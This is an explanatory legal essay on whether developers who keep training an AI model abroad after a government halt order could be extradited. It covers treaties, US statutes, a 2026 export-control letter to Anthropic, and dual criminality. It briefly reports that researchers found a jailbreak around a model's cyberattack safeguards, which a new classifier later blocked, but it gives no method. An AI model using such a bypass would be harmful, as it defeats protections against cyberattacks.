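# Extraditing AI developers who defy a national halt order

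## What a halt order is and how extradition works

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop training, running or sharing an AI system. Extradition is the formal surrender of a person by one state to another for trial or punishment. It becomes relevant when some of the people bound by a halt order go abroad and continue the work. Training a large AI model is a long calculation on many specialized computers, and a handful of people can direct it over a network from another country, using rented machines. The police of the state that gave the order have no powers there, so their government has to ask for the people back. In extradition law, the state that asks is called the requesting state, and the state where the people are, whose courts and ministers decide whether to hand them over, is called the requested state.

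No one is known to have been extradited for defying an AI halt order. Such orders barely exist, and the closest example is a June 2026 letter from the US Commerce Department. Predictions about how an extradition would go therefore have to rely on general extradition law and on cases about export controls, sanctions, hacking and fraud.

### Directive, decree and statute

States extradite people for crimes, and disobeying an official is not always a crime. So it matters a good deal how a government gives a halt order legal force.

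The quickest way to order a halt is an administrative directive, which is an instruction from a ministry or agency to a company under an existing law. Because the legislature plays no part, the directive can go out the same day. Whether disobeying it is a crime depends on the existing law, whose drafters may have had a quite different purpose in mind.

To issue an emergency decree, a president or cabinet declares an emergency and then uses the powers that the declaration unlocks. In the United States the obvious law to use is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June letter, considers whether the administration could have used that act instead, and finds it an even weaker legal basis than the export law Commerce relied on. Congress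 barred the use of the act against "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model and its output. A president had already declared an emergency over information technology, but it was aimed at imports. The act would also give a president little power over a domestic training run with no foreign customers or investors.

The slow way is a criminal statute, in which the legislature makes it an offense to continue training after an order and sets the sentence. A foreign judge can see at once from such a law what the crime is. The United States had no such law in June 2026. Ten days before the letter, the White House had issued an executive order on reviewing advanced models before release, but that order expressly did not create mandatory licensing, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes.

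This list excludes requests. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the White House also asked OpenAI that month to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners. A company that ignored such a request would have broken no order, so no state could ask for anyone's extradition over it.

### The directive of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace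 what followed to June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials and then spoke to the Treasury Secretary.

The next day, the government delivered an ultimatum by phone. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but gave no further details. (An administration official told Axios that the two sides had already been talking for hours.) The models were still up when the 90 minutes ran out. Some accounts, including Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, treat the 90 minutes as the deadline for obeying the written order. The Axios sequence fits better with Anthropic's *Statement on the US government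 directive to suspend access* (2026), in which the company says the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

That order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to apply for a license before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the two models, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and it covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". The letter therefore applied to a French researcher on a work visa at Anthropic's own offices, though not to citizens or lawful permanent residents. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply.

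Anthropic shut out everyone, including American customers, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter, both models were offline, while Anthropic's other models kept running.

Lawyers doubted the letter almost as soon as they learned of it. Commerce had used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a single company, privately and without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never before used so broadly. The regulation Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence uses by specific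 countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter applied it to foreigners of every nationality and, as the Harvard Law Review essay observes, did not explain which military-intelligence use Fable or Mythos served.

The deeper problem is whether using Fable involves an "export" at all. A user types a prompt and gets an answer. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the working model, stay on Anthropic's servers, and the user never sees them or the source code. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and under a rule Commerce issued in 2016, potential access is not a release. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The government's best reply is probably that access leaks the technology through distillation, in which a rival puts an enormous number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers.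 The Harvard Law Review essay answers this with a comparison to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer executes, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. It is hard to see why distillation should count as a release if that possibility does not.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government's case. Writing before the text of the letter came out, he calls the legal framework "facially plausible". He thinks export control applies most clearly to the weights, and that some outputs might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. But he too doubts that using a model remotely is an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which he reads as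 a sign that existing law did not cover it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground".

Four members of the House also questioned the procedure. In a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires for new controls on emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). Legion, a legal-technology company, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and negotiated instead of suing.

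The negotiation worked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), citing Lutnick's letter, reports that on June 26 he let a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the terms. On June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had built a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.

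The directive restricted access to two finished models. It did not order anyone to stop training, and Anthropic trained the new classifier while the controls were in force. The company also complied the same evening, so prosecutors had nobody to pursue. This makes the directive a weak precedent for a halt on training. Export law would also be an awkward way to impose one, because it applies when technology leaves the country or reaches a foreigner. American citizens training a model in the United States export nothing. A control on the weights could exclude foreign staff from the project, which might badly slow work at a company that depends on them, but their American colleagues could continue.

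### An executive and an engineer

Suppose State A orders a company on its territory to halt a training run. One of the company's executives holds passports from both A and B, and one of its engineers is a citizen of B only. Both are working in A when the order comes. They leave for State B, rent computers, and continue the run, and State A wants B to extradite them.

Many countries refuse to surrender their own citizens, and B can claim both people as citizens, although A can claim the executive too. Both were in A when the order arrived, so A can argue that it bound them on A's own soil. However, the conduct A most objects to is now happening in B.

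Their positions would also depend on the form of the order. Under an export control like the one of June 2026, the engineer would have needed a license to access the model even while working in A, unless she was a permanent resident there. The executive, a citizen of A, could have kept working with it in A, and the control would have applied to him only when he took the weights to B. A criminal statute against continued training would apply to both of them equally.

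### From charge to surrender

Extradition procedure varies by country, but the American version is an adequate model. *International Extradition*, a 2020 guide from the law firm Arnold & Porter, covers both the requests the United States receives and those it makes.

Extradition starts with A's prosecutors, who must charge the executive and the engineer with a specific crime and persuade a judge to order their arrest. The halt order is only part of the evidence they need. In the United States, a prosecutor who wants someone returned from abroad must first send the request to the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, rather than directly to a foreign counterpart. The office's lawyers check that a treaty is in force, that both countries treat the conduct as a crime, that the person's citizenship does not rule out surrender, and that the time limit for prosecution has not run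 out. The State Department then does its own review.

This paperwork takes time, and the executive and the engineer may move to a third country in the meantime. Most modern treaties therefore allow provisional arrest, in which A asks B to detain them immediately and sends the full papers later. The arrest would be the first time anyone physically stopped them from working. The treaty limits how long B can hold them provisionally, for instance to 45 or 90 days, and B can release them if the formal request has not arrived by then.

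A's embassy presents the formal request to B's government through diplomatic channels, with a file that identifies the person and contains the text of the relevant laws, the facts and history of the case, and the charges. The file includes translations where the treaty requires them. Providing the legal text could be a problem if the halt order was issued in secret, because the government would have to explain the order to a foreign court. The June letter, for example, was private until the press published it.

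A judge in the requested state then holds a hearing. An American judge asks whether a treaty is in force, whether the person in court is the person wanted, whether the treaty covers the crime, whether there is enough evidence, and whether any ground of refusal in the treaty applies. The judge does not decide guilt, which is left to any later trial in A.

The person can then challenge the ruling. In the United States there is no direct appeal from the judge's finding, so the person's lawyers petition for habeas corpus, a remedy against unlawful detention, and can appeal if they lose. Other countries have ordinary appeals, but they differ on whether the appeal comes before or after the government's decision on extradition.

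Even if the judge finds that every condition for extradition is met, the government must still decide whether to surrender the person. In the United States, the Secretary of State makes this decision and may refuse. The State Department reads submissions from the person's lawyers and family, and considers how the requesting state is likely to treat the person and whether its motives are political. In a case involving AI developers, B's minister might also consider other factors, such as whether B would like to have the model. If the government approves surrender, officials of the two states arrange the transfer and the person boards a plane under guard. The whole process often takes years.

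### What the treaty settles

In an extradition treaty, each state promises to arrest and surrender people the other wants, provided that the treaty's conditions are met and no exception applies. The United States has such treaties with more than 100 countries and, with a narrow exception, surrenders nobody without one. If A and B have no treaty, B has no obligation to surrender the pair, though some countries' laws would allow it as a courtesy.

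Treaties from before the 1970s usually list crimes, such as murder and larceny, and allow extradition only for those. The lists don't include training a neural network, so under such a treaty A would have to find a listed crime in the same events. It might try to present the removal of the model's weights as larceny. Most modern treaties have no list and instead require that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Most treaties also protect a person from a second trial, so if a court in B had already convicted or acquitted the engineer of the same offense, A could not have her extradited.

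Extradition treaties also exclude petty crimes by requiring that an offense carry a possible prison term of some minimum length, usually one year in modern treaties. The European Convention on Extradition of 1957 and the 2003 treaty between the United States and the United Kingdom both require a possible term of at least a year under the laws of both countries. The test is the longest sentence the law allows, not the one a court would be likely to impose. If A punishes defiance of a halt order with only a fine, or with at most six months in prison, B has no duty under such a treaty to surrender anyone, however dangerous the training run may be. A government that wants extradition to back up its halt orders therefore has to set a long enough maximum sentence before the developers leave.

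How much A must prove depends on which state it asks. When a foreign state asks the United States to extradite someone, American judges require at least probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed the crime. A conviction requires far more. The person may offer evidence that explains away the requesting state's case, but generally may not call witnesses just to contradict it. Many European states require less. Under the 1957 convention, the requesting state generally sends the warrant, the relevant law and a description of the offense, and need not provide evidence that the person committed it.

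Under the American standard, A would have to show that the order covered this training run, that the two people knew of it, and that they went on anyway. Rental invoices and login records might be enough to show that they went on. Knowledge is easier to show for the executive, because governments address such letters to the people at the top (Lutnick's went to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei), and an executive who has read one cannot easily claim not to have known of the order. For the engineer, A would need a message or a witness to show that somebody had told her what the order said. She could try to explain the login records, for instance by showing that they came from another project that the order didn't cover. If she only disputed their accuracy, an American judge would probably leave that question to the trial in A.

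If both of them lose and B sends them back, A still may not try them for whatever it likes. Under the rule of speciality (American lawyers say "specialty"), the requesting state may try or punish a surrendered person only for the offenses for which the requested state granted surrender. Arnold & Porter give a common modern wording, from the treaty between the United States and Cyprus. Under that wording, A could rename the offense if the facts were the same and the renamed offense was extraditable, or charge a lesser version of it. A could also prosecute anything the person did after the surrender. For other charges A would need B's consent, even if A's prosecutors found out only after taking custody of the executive that he had also lied to investors.

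Prosecutors therefore put every charge they care about into the first request, and the requested state can grant some and refuse others. If B extradited A's executive for stealing the weights but refused the charge of defying the halt order, A could try him for theft but would need B's consent to try him for continuing the training run.

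## When defying the order is a crime, and for whom

Defying a halt order is a crime only if the legislature has already made it one. In *United States v. Eaton* (1892), a wholesale oleomargarine dealer had failed to keep the books that a tax regulation required. The Supreme Court held that he had committed no crime, because Congress had not made it an offense to break the regulation. In *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), the Court allowed the prosecution of two men who had grazed sheep on a forest reserve without the permit required by the Agriculture Secretary's rules, because a statute made breaking those rules an offense and fixed the penalty. Under a similar statute for halt orders, officials can choose the company, the model and the time. Defying the order is extraditable only if the maximum sentence is long enough to meet the treaty's requirement.

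A government without such a statute could ask a court for an injunction. Disobeying a federal judge's order is criminal contempt, for which US law sets no maximum sentence. An injunction against a company also binds its officers and employees once they have actual notice of it. But the judge could grant the injunction only if some other law entitled the government to a halt, and there may be no such law.

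### Existing American statutes

If State A is the United States, its prosecutors would probably look at three statutes, none of which Congress wrote with training runs in mind. All three punish only willful violations, which roughly means that the person must have known the conduct was unlawful.

| Statute | Offense | Longest prison term | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Exporting controlled technology without a license, or breaking an order made under the act | 20 years | Follows American technology from country to country; restricts Americans abroad in a few kinds of work |
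| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Breaking an order made under a declared emergency, or causing someone else to break it | 20 years | Americans abroad, if the order covers them; foreigners who draw in an American company or bank |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Disobeying an order about contracts, materials or facilities for national defense | 1 year | None stated |

The Defense Production Act is the weakest of the three for extradition because its maximum sentence is only one year. That just meets the sentence requirement in the American treaty with the United Kingdom, but the treaty with Canada requires a maximum of more than one year. So does the 2003 extradition agreement between the United States and the European Union, in the clause that replaced the lists of crimes in older treaties with member states. Charging the engineer with conspiracy under the general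 federal statute would not help, because that statute caps the sentence at the maximum for the planned offense when that offense is a misdemeanor. It is also doubtful that the act permits a halt at all. Congress passed it to make factories fill military orders first. A president could perhaps use it to divert a company's computers to defense work, but forbidding a training run outright would stretch the act much further.

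The Export Control Reform Act, the law behind Lutnick's threat of criminal penalties in June 2026, carries sentences long enough for extradition. Besides unlicensed exports, the act forbids people to use, store or service items they know were exported illegally. If the executive took controlled weights to B without a license and the engineer knew it, she would commit a further violation by continuing the run from them, assuming that American law applies to her in B.

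The two could avoid much of this by leaving the weights behind and starting again. They would still have their know-how, and explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague can be an export, but a prosecutor would have to prove what they explained and to whom. American export regulations also restrict what Americans may do abroad even when no American technology is involved, but only for a short list of activities. These are chiefly work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, on missiles, and for the military intelligence services of certain countries. The list does not include ordinary commercial training runs.

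The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies to threats that come wholly or in substantial part from abroad, so it is a poor tool against a domestic run but becomes more useful once the executive and the engineer have set up in B. The president could declare the project in B a threat and forbid Americans to work for it, supply it or pay it. The defense could still invoke the exemption for informational materials.

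### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that comes much closer to a halt order with criminal penalties. It would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" and pause work on other advanced AI. The pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department.

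A prosecutor would find the pause much easier to enforce than the ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, sets a higher bar by requiring the system to exceed human performance across most domains. Expert witnesses could disagree about whether a half-trained model met either definition.

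Prosecutors could calculate whether a training run had crossed the threshold for the pause. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second will reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days, and rental invoices would show how many chips the developers had and for how long. If the police arrived on the twentieth day, prosecutors could still charge an attempt, since the penalties cover anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions.

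The maximum sentence is 20 years, long enough to meet the sentence threshold in any modern extradition treaty. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter. It is less clear which individuals could go to prison. The sponsors' summary refers only to "persons". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a narrower group, "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly violate the law. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* refers to "executives or rogue actors".

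If the narrower descriptions are right, the offense clearly covers the executive but may not cover the engineer, because an ordinary employee is neither a decisionmaker nor unaffiliated. She might become liable if she resigned and then continued the work in B on her own. The drafters may well have meant to punish decisionmakers and spare their staff, but this would exclude some of the people most able to continue a run.

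Prosecutors might try to charge the engineer as the executive's accomplice. They tried something similar with Lawrence Hoskins, a British executive who worked in Paris for the French engineering group Alstom, accusing him of approving bribes to Indonesian officials. The American law against foreign bribery lists who can commit the offense, and in 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that prosecutors could not use conspiracy or accomplice charges against a foreigner abroad who was not on the list. If the Sanders bill names only certain people, the engineer's lawyers would cite that ruling.

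The sponsors' summary contains no rule about work done abroad. It leaves foreign development to international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls, and Tom's Guide describes the ban as one on development in the United States. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, a rule the Supreme Court restated in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). Unless the ban clearly covers work abroad, Americans who moved their project to B would not violate it by training a model there. Prosecutors could still use the word "circumvent" to argue that someone who shipped the weights and booked foreign machines while in the United States had already attempted to circumvent the pause.

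A clause with broader reach would not be hard to write. The sponsors compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone "inside or outside of the United States" to knowingly take part in developing an atomic weapon, and it expressly covers American nationals who do so abroad. Similar wording in an AI statute would settle most of the argument about the executive, though the engineer could still object that she is not an American.

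According to Tom's Guide, the bill would also let the new department order developers to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. These would be halt orders in the full sense. The sponsors' summary lists prison terms for breaching the pauses and prohibitions but does not mention the department's individual orders, so whether defying one could lead to prison would depend on the wording of the penalty clause.

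The bill is in committee and unlikely to become law soon. The Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, published in the Los Angeles Times, says it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that he would not "stifle growth" of the technology. Milder AI oversight has some support in both parties. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from the two parties asked their leaders in September to fast-track pending bills.

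Two of the milder proposals involve shutdowns. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses catastrophic risk. Scripps News mentions no criminal penalties in either. A developer could comply with the Kill Switch Act's requirement and still refuse to shut down a model. The FRONTIER Act's power to step in is closer to a halt order, but it would support extradition only if Congress made resisting it punishable by prison.

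### Whether American law reaches State B

A criminal statute that covers conduct abroad must also satisfy international law, which requires a recognized link between the state and the conduct or the person. The usual links are territory, nationality and effects, and they apply very differently to the executive and the engineer.

Territory is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction. A can punish any breach of the order that the two committed in A after it arrived, regardless of the engineer's nationality. That includes copying the weights to a foreign server from her desk in A, or transferring the deposit from A for the machines in B. Boarding a plane is not itself a crime unless a court or a statute has forbidden her to leave.

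A conspiracy charge makes the territorial link more useful. The crime is the agreement to break the law, though many statutes also require some step toward carrying it out. If the executive and the engineer agreed in A to continue the run in B, they committed that crime in A, even if all the later computation ran in B. The Export Control Reform Act punishes a willful conspiracy as severely as the export itself, with up to 20 years in prison. A's prosecutors would therefore have good reason to build their case around the last days before departure. But the developers may have left few records of those days, and two people who each decided separately to leave have not conspired.

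A can claim jurisdiction over work the executive did after leaving because the executive is its citizen. The leading American case is *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). Harry Blackmer, an oilman, was living in France when prosecutors wanted him as a witness in the Teapot Dome bribery trials. An American consul served him with subpoenas, he ignored them, and a court in Washington fined him $60,000 for contempt. The Supreme Court upheld the fines because a citizen who lives abroad still owes obedience to American law. The executive's second passport would not remove that duty.

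The engineer owes A no such duty once she has left. (If she was a permanent resident, American export regulations would still treat her as a "U.S. person" abroad while she kept that status.) The Supreme Court considered a case with defendants much like these two in *United States v. Bowman* (1922). Prosecutors had accused three Americans and a British subject of plotting, at sea and in Rio de Janeiro, to defraud a shipping corporation that the US government owned. The Court held that the statute covered the Americans' acts abroad. It left jurisdiction over the Briton, who had not been caught, to be considered when he came to trial.

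A might argue instead that her work in B has effects in A. The classic statement of this principle comes from *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), in which Michigan sought a man's extradition from Illinois. Justice Holmes wrote that a state may punish acts outside its borders "intended to produce and producing detrimental effects within it". A training run fits this test poorly, because the engineer probably intends to build a good model, and her work has done no harm in A while she is still building it. A's government wants her arrested to prevent a catastrophe that may never come. The argument would be much stronger if she had released the model and someone had used it to hack A's hospitals, but by then the halt order would have failed.

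International law's protective principle also lets a state punish foreigners for certain acts abroad that threaten its security, even before they cause harm. In 1985 a federal judge in Boston relied on it to let prosecutors try Alfred Zehe, an East German physicist, for spying on the United States from Mexico and East Germany. States developed the principle for acts aimed at a particular state, such as espionage and counterfeiting. Even if an uncontrolled AI system threatens A's security more than a few stolen documents do, as A would say, the engineer's run is not aimed at A, and if it is dangerous, it endangers B at least as much.

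In practice, prosecutors would look for a link between the foreign project and the United States. Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a manager at a Turkish state-owned bank, helped Iran spend its oil money. An appeals court upheld his conviction under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 2020 because the scheme had caused banks in New York to provide services to Iran. For the engineer, the link might be servers rented from an American cloud company, a payment in dollars, or a login to her old employer's network. It would have to involve a breach of an American rule, and B's courts could still find the connection too weak. If she used local machines, local money and weights trained from scratch, A would have few grounds for jurisdiction except the effects of her work and the protective principle.

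The same is true if A issues the order after the engineer has left. Her work in A before the order cannot count as defying it, because American law does not allow Congress or an agency to make past conduct criminal. A statute or order could apply to later work, and the order would bind the executive, as a citizen, once it reached him. In Blackmer's case Congress had passed a law for serving subpoenas on citizens abroad, and a government planning a halt order would want an equivalent. With the engineer, A would be instructing a foreigner in her own country. She might know about the order, and even agree that the run was dangerous, without having any legal duty to A to stop.

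### Knowledge, advice and who directed the run

Willfulness is easiest to prove when someone has warned the defendant. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, shared data from an Air Force drone project with Chinese and Iranian graduate students and took some of it to China. The university's export-control officer had told him that the law restricted the work. He was convicted under the Arms Export Control Act, which covers military technology, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2011. The prosecution had to prove that he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the government's list of controlled items.

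An executive whose lawyers told him that the order did not cover the run could argue that he believed he was obeying the law. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a sincere misunderstanding of what the tax laws require is a defense to a charge of willfulness, but a considered view that those laws are invalid is not. Courts have not settled how far this rule extends to other statutes. Applied to a letter like Lutnick's, it would help an executive whose lawyers had concluded that remote use of a model is not an export. It would do much less for one who understood the order but thought the Commerce Department had no right to issue it. A hastily drafted order therefore makes the later criminal case harder, because reasonable doubts about its meaning make the executive's mistake more believable.

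The engineer may have heard only that there was "some problem with Washington". Under the existing statutes, prosecutors would have to show that she knew she was breaking the law or deliberately avoided finding out. According to Tom's Guide, the Sanders bill would require only recklessness, which normally means that she was aware of a substantial risk that the work was illegal and carried on without good reason. For junior staff, the lower standard could matter more than the length of the prison sentence.

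Prosecutors must also establish who directed the training. American law treats a person who orders or induces a crime as if he had committed it himself, so the executive can be guilty even if he never typed a command. A message that approved the rental budget after the halt order, or set a date for the next stage of training, would be good evidence. His job title alone would not be enough. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a warehouse because he had the power to prevent the violation, but the food-safety law in that case required no proof of intent.

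The engineer's work leaves more traces, such as code changes and records of each restart after a crash. These are not conclusive, because colleagues share accounts and a script can restart a job days after its author has stopped paying attention. To convict her as an accomplice, prosecutors would also have to show that she knew about the crime early enough to walk away, as the Supreme Court held in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). If she learned of the order on Monday and restarted the run on Tuesday, the timestamp would be evidence against her, but her work before she learned of the order would not be a crime.

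## Dual criminality: whether the act is also a crime where the developer is found

Even if A's prosecutors can prove that the executive and the engineer knew about the order and kept the run going, B will refuse the request if the same behavior is not a crime under B's own law. Lawyers call this requirement dual criminality, though British and Canadian judges say "double criminality". It is probably the biggest legal obstacle to extraditing anyone for defying a halt order, because few if any countries have made it a crime to continue a training run.

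The requirement comes from the principle of reciprocity, under which B need not extradite people for something it would never ask A to punish. *Extraditing the Individual in the Meng Wanzhou Decision* (Silver, 2020) describes it as a way for states to accept that their laws differ while still insisting on some consistency. The requirement also protects the engineer, who can learn from B's laws what could get her arrested there without studying the laws of every country that might object to her work.

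### Comparing crimes or comparing conduct

A court can apply dual criminality in two ways. Under the offense test, the judge compares the legal definition of A's crime with that of a crime in B and checks that the elements match. Under the conduct test, the judge asks whether what the person allegedly did would be a crime in B under any name.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, chose the conduct test in *Norris v Government of the United States of America* (2008). The judges wanted to spare British courts from analyzing foreign criminal law in every case, which had long slowed extradition. Most of the common-law world, including Canada, uses the same test.

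American prosecutors accused Ian Norris, the former chief executive of the British manufacturer Morgan Crucible, of fixing the prices of carbon products and then obstructing the investigation. Price-fixing alone was not a crime in Britain at the time, so Britain could not extradite him on that charge. It could extradite him for obstruction because obstructing a similar British investigation would have been a crime. It did so in 2010, and an American jury convicted him of conspiring to obstruct justice.

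Under the conduct test, B's law does not have to mention AI training to cover defiance of a halt order. A general law against disobeying a technology regulator's safety orders might be enough. But if the conduct would not break any law in B, the test is not met.

### El-Khouri and the place of the act

The executive and the engineer will do much of their work in B while defying A's order. The leading British authority on this situation is the UK Supreme Court's *El-Khouri v Government of the United States of America* (2025).

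Joseph El-Khouri, a British-Lebanese citizen living in the United Kingdom, allegedly paid a middleman for secret information about mergers involving six American companies. The information came from two analysts in the London offices of investment banks. El-Khouri allegedly used it to bet on the companies' share prices through a British broker, without owning the shares, and made nearly $2 million. A New York grand jury charged him with 17 offenses. Both sides agreed that the alleged conduct could amount to insider dealing under British law, although the British financial regulator had investigated and found too little evidence to prosecute.

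Section 137 of the Extradition Act 2003 contains two versions of the conduct test. Subsection (3) applies when the conduct occurs in the requesting state. The judge asks whether the same conduct in the United Kingdom would be an offense with a possible sentence of at least 12 months. Lawyers call this exercise transposition. Subsection (4) applies when the conduct occurs outside the requesting state and is harder to satisfy. It requires that equivalent conduct "in corresponding circumstances" be an offense that British law punishes even when committed abroad.

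The United States relied on subsection (3), even though El-Khouri had done almost everything in Britain. It based its argument on *Office of the King's Prosecutor, Brussels v Cando Armas* (2005), which concerned a man who had run a people-smuggling ring into Belgium from London. Some of his conduct took place in Belgium, and the House of Lords held that this was enough. Lord Hope, one of the judges, added that acts elsewhere also count as conduct in the requesting state if the person intended them to cause harm there. The lower courts accepted that El-Khouri's trading had probably affected American markets, so they treated it as conduct in the United States.

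El-Khouri's lawyers had not disputed this step. The Supreme Court judges raised it themselves and concluded that Lord Hope was wrong. "Conduct" ordinarily means what a person does, not the effects of doing it. On Lord Hope's reading, the same act could be both in and outside the requesting state, although the statute treats these as alternatives. The judges also saw no reason why the rules on when a British court may try someone for acts abroad should decide where an act took place. A court must therefore look at where the person physically acted and ignore minor details. El-Khouri's only relevant act in the United States was paying for the middleman's hotel room in New York, which the judges considered incidental.

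The case therefore fell under subsection (4), and the court had to construct what it called a mirror image of the facts. It moved everything El-Khouri did in Britain outside Britain, and moved the American elements to Britain. The imagined trader was in the United States, used an American broker and bet on the prices of British shares. Britain could not prosecute that trader for insider dealing, because its statute requires the dealer, the broker or the regulated market where the dealing takes place to be in the United Kingdom.

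The United States then based its case on two other British crimes. It had to concede that offenses under the Fraud Act do not apply to conduct abroad, and the court held that the money-laundering offense it relied on does not either. In February 2025 the judges unanimously quashed the extradition order. They reasoned that Britain should allow other states as much jurisdiction as it claims for itself, but no more.

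The ruling still allows extradition for some acts committed outside the requesting state. Clifford Chance's *UK Supreme Court Narrows Test for Extradition* (2025) points out that some British offenses cover acts abroad. For example, a person overseas can commit market manipulation under British law by creating a false impression in the United Kingdom. If someone in London manipulated an American market in the same way, extradition would be possible, because manipulating a British market from America would be a British crime. The firm also thinks the ruling casts doubt on an earlier decision to extradite a London banker over bribes in Ghana, because the judge had relied on harm to the American banking system.

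### Three training runs directed from London

Suppose the United States asks the United Kingdom to extradite a developer for defying a halt order. Britain has no offense of continuing a training run after an order to stop. The closest may be in the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which provides up to five years in prison for disobeying a minister's order about the acquisition of a company or an asset, but a training run is not an acquisition. The charge would therefore fail the dual criminality test today, wherever the developer had worked. Where the developer had worked would start to matter if Parliament passed a halt statute with a long enough sentence.

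Suppose first that they fly to London before they break the order, then rent machines and direct the entire run from there. Because all the conduct is outside the United States, the court has to reverse the facts and imagine two people in California who continue a run that Britain has ordered them to stop. If the British statute covered only work done in Britain, those two people would have committed no British crime, and the request would fail. Oddly, if the statute also made it a crime to defy a foreign halt order from British soil, British police could arrest the developers for the London run, but Britain still could not extradite them for it.

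A statute that also covered British citizens abroad would probably be enough for the executive, who has both passports. The engineer's case is less clear, because the Supreme Court explained how to swap places but had no reason to decide whether a judge should swap nationalities too. If she remains British after the swap, the test is satisfied, because Britain could prosecute her for defying a British order in California. If the judge treats her as an American, to reflect that the United States is pursuing a foreigner, the test fails. The second approach seems to fit the purpose of the test better, because it compares the claim the United States is actually making with one that Britain would make.

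Alternatively, the order might arrive on a Friday, and the two might keep the run going in California over the weekend, then fly to London and continue it there. The Supreme Court did not question the main holding of *Cando Armas*, that conduct can occur in the requesting state even if part of it takes place elsewhere. If subsection (3) applied, a British statute that did not apply abroad would be enough. But the court said that conduct divided between the requesting state and the United Kingdom could raise a "difficult question of classification", which it left open. A British court might well decide that three months of work in London outweighed one weekend in California.

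American prosecutors could avoid the problem by bringing a separate charge for what the pair did that weekend and requesting extradition on that charge alone. They would then need Britain's consent to try the pair for what they did during the months in London. If the pair agreed in California to continue the run from London, that agreement might support a separate conspiracy charge.

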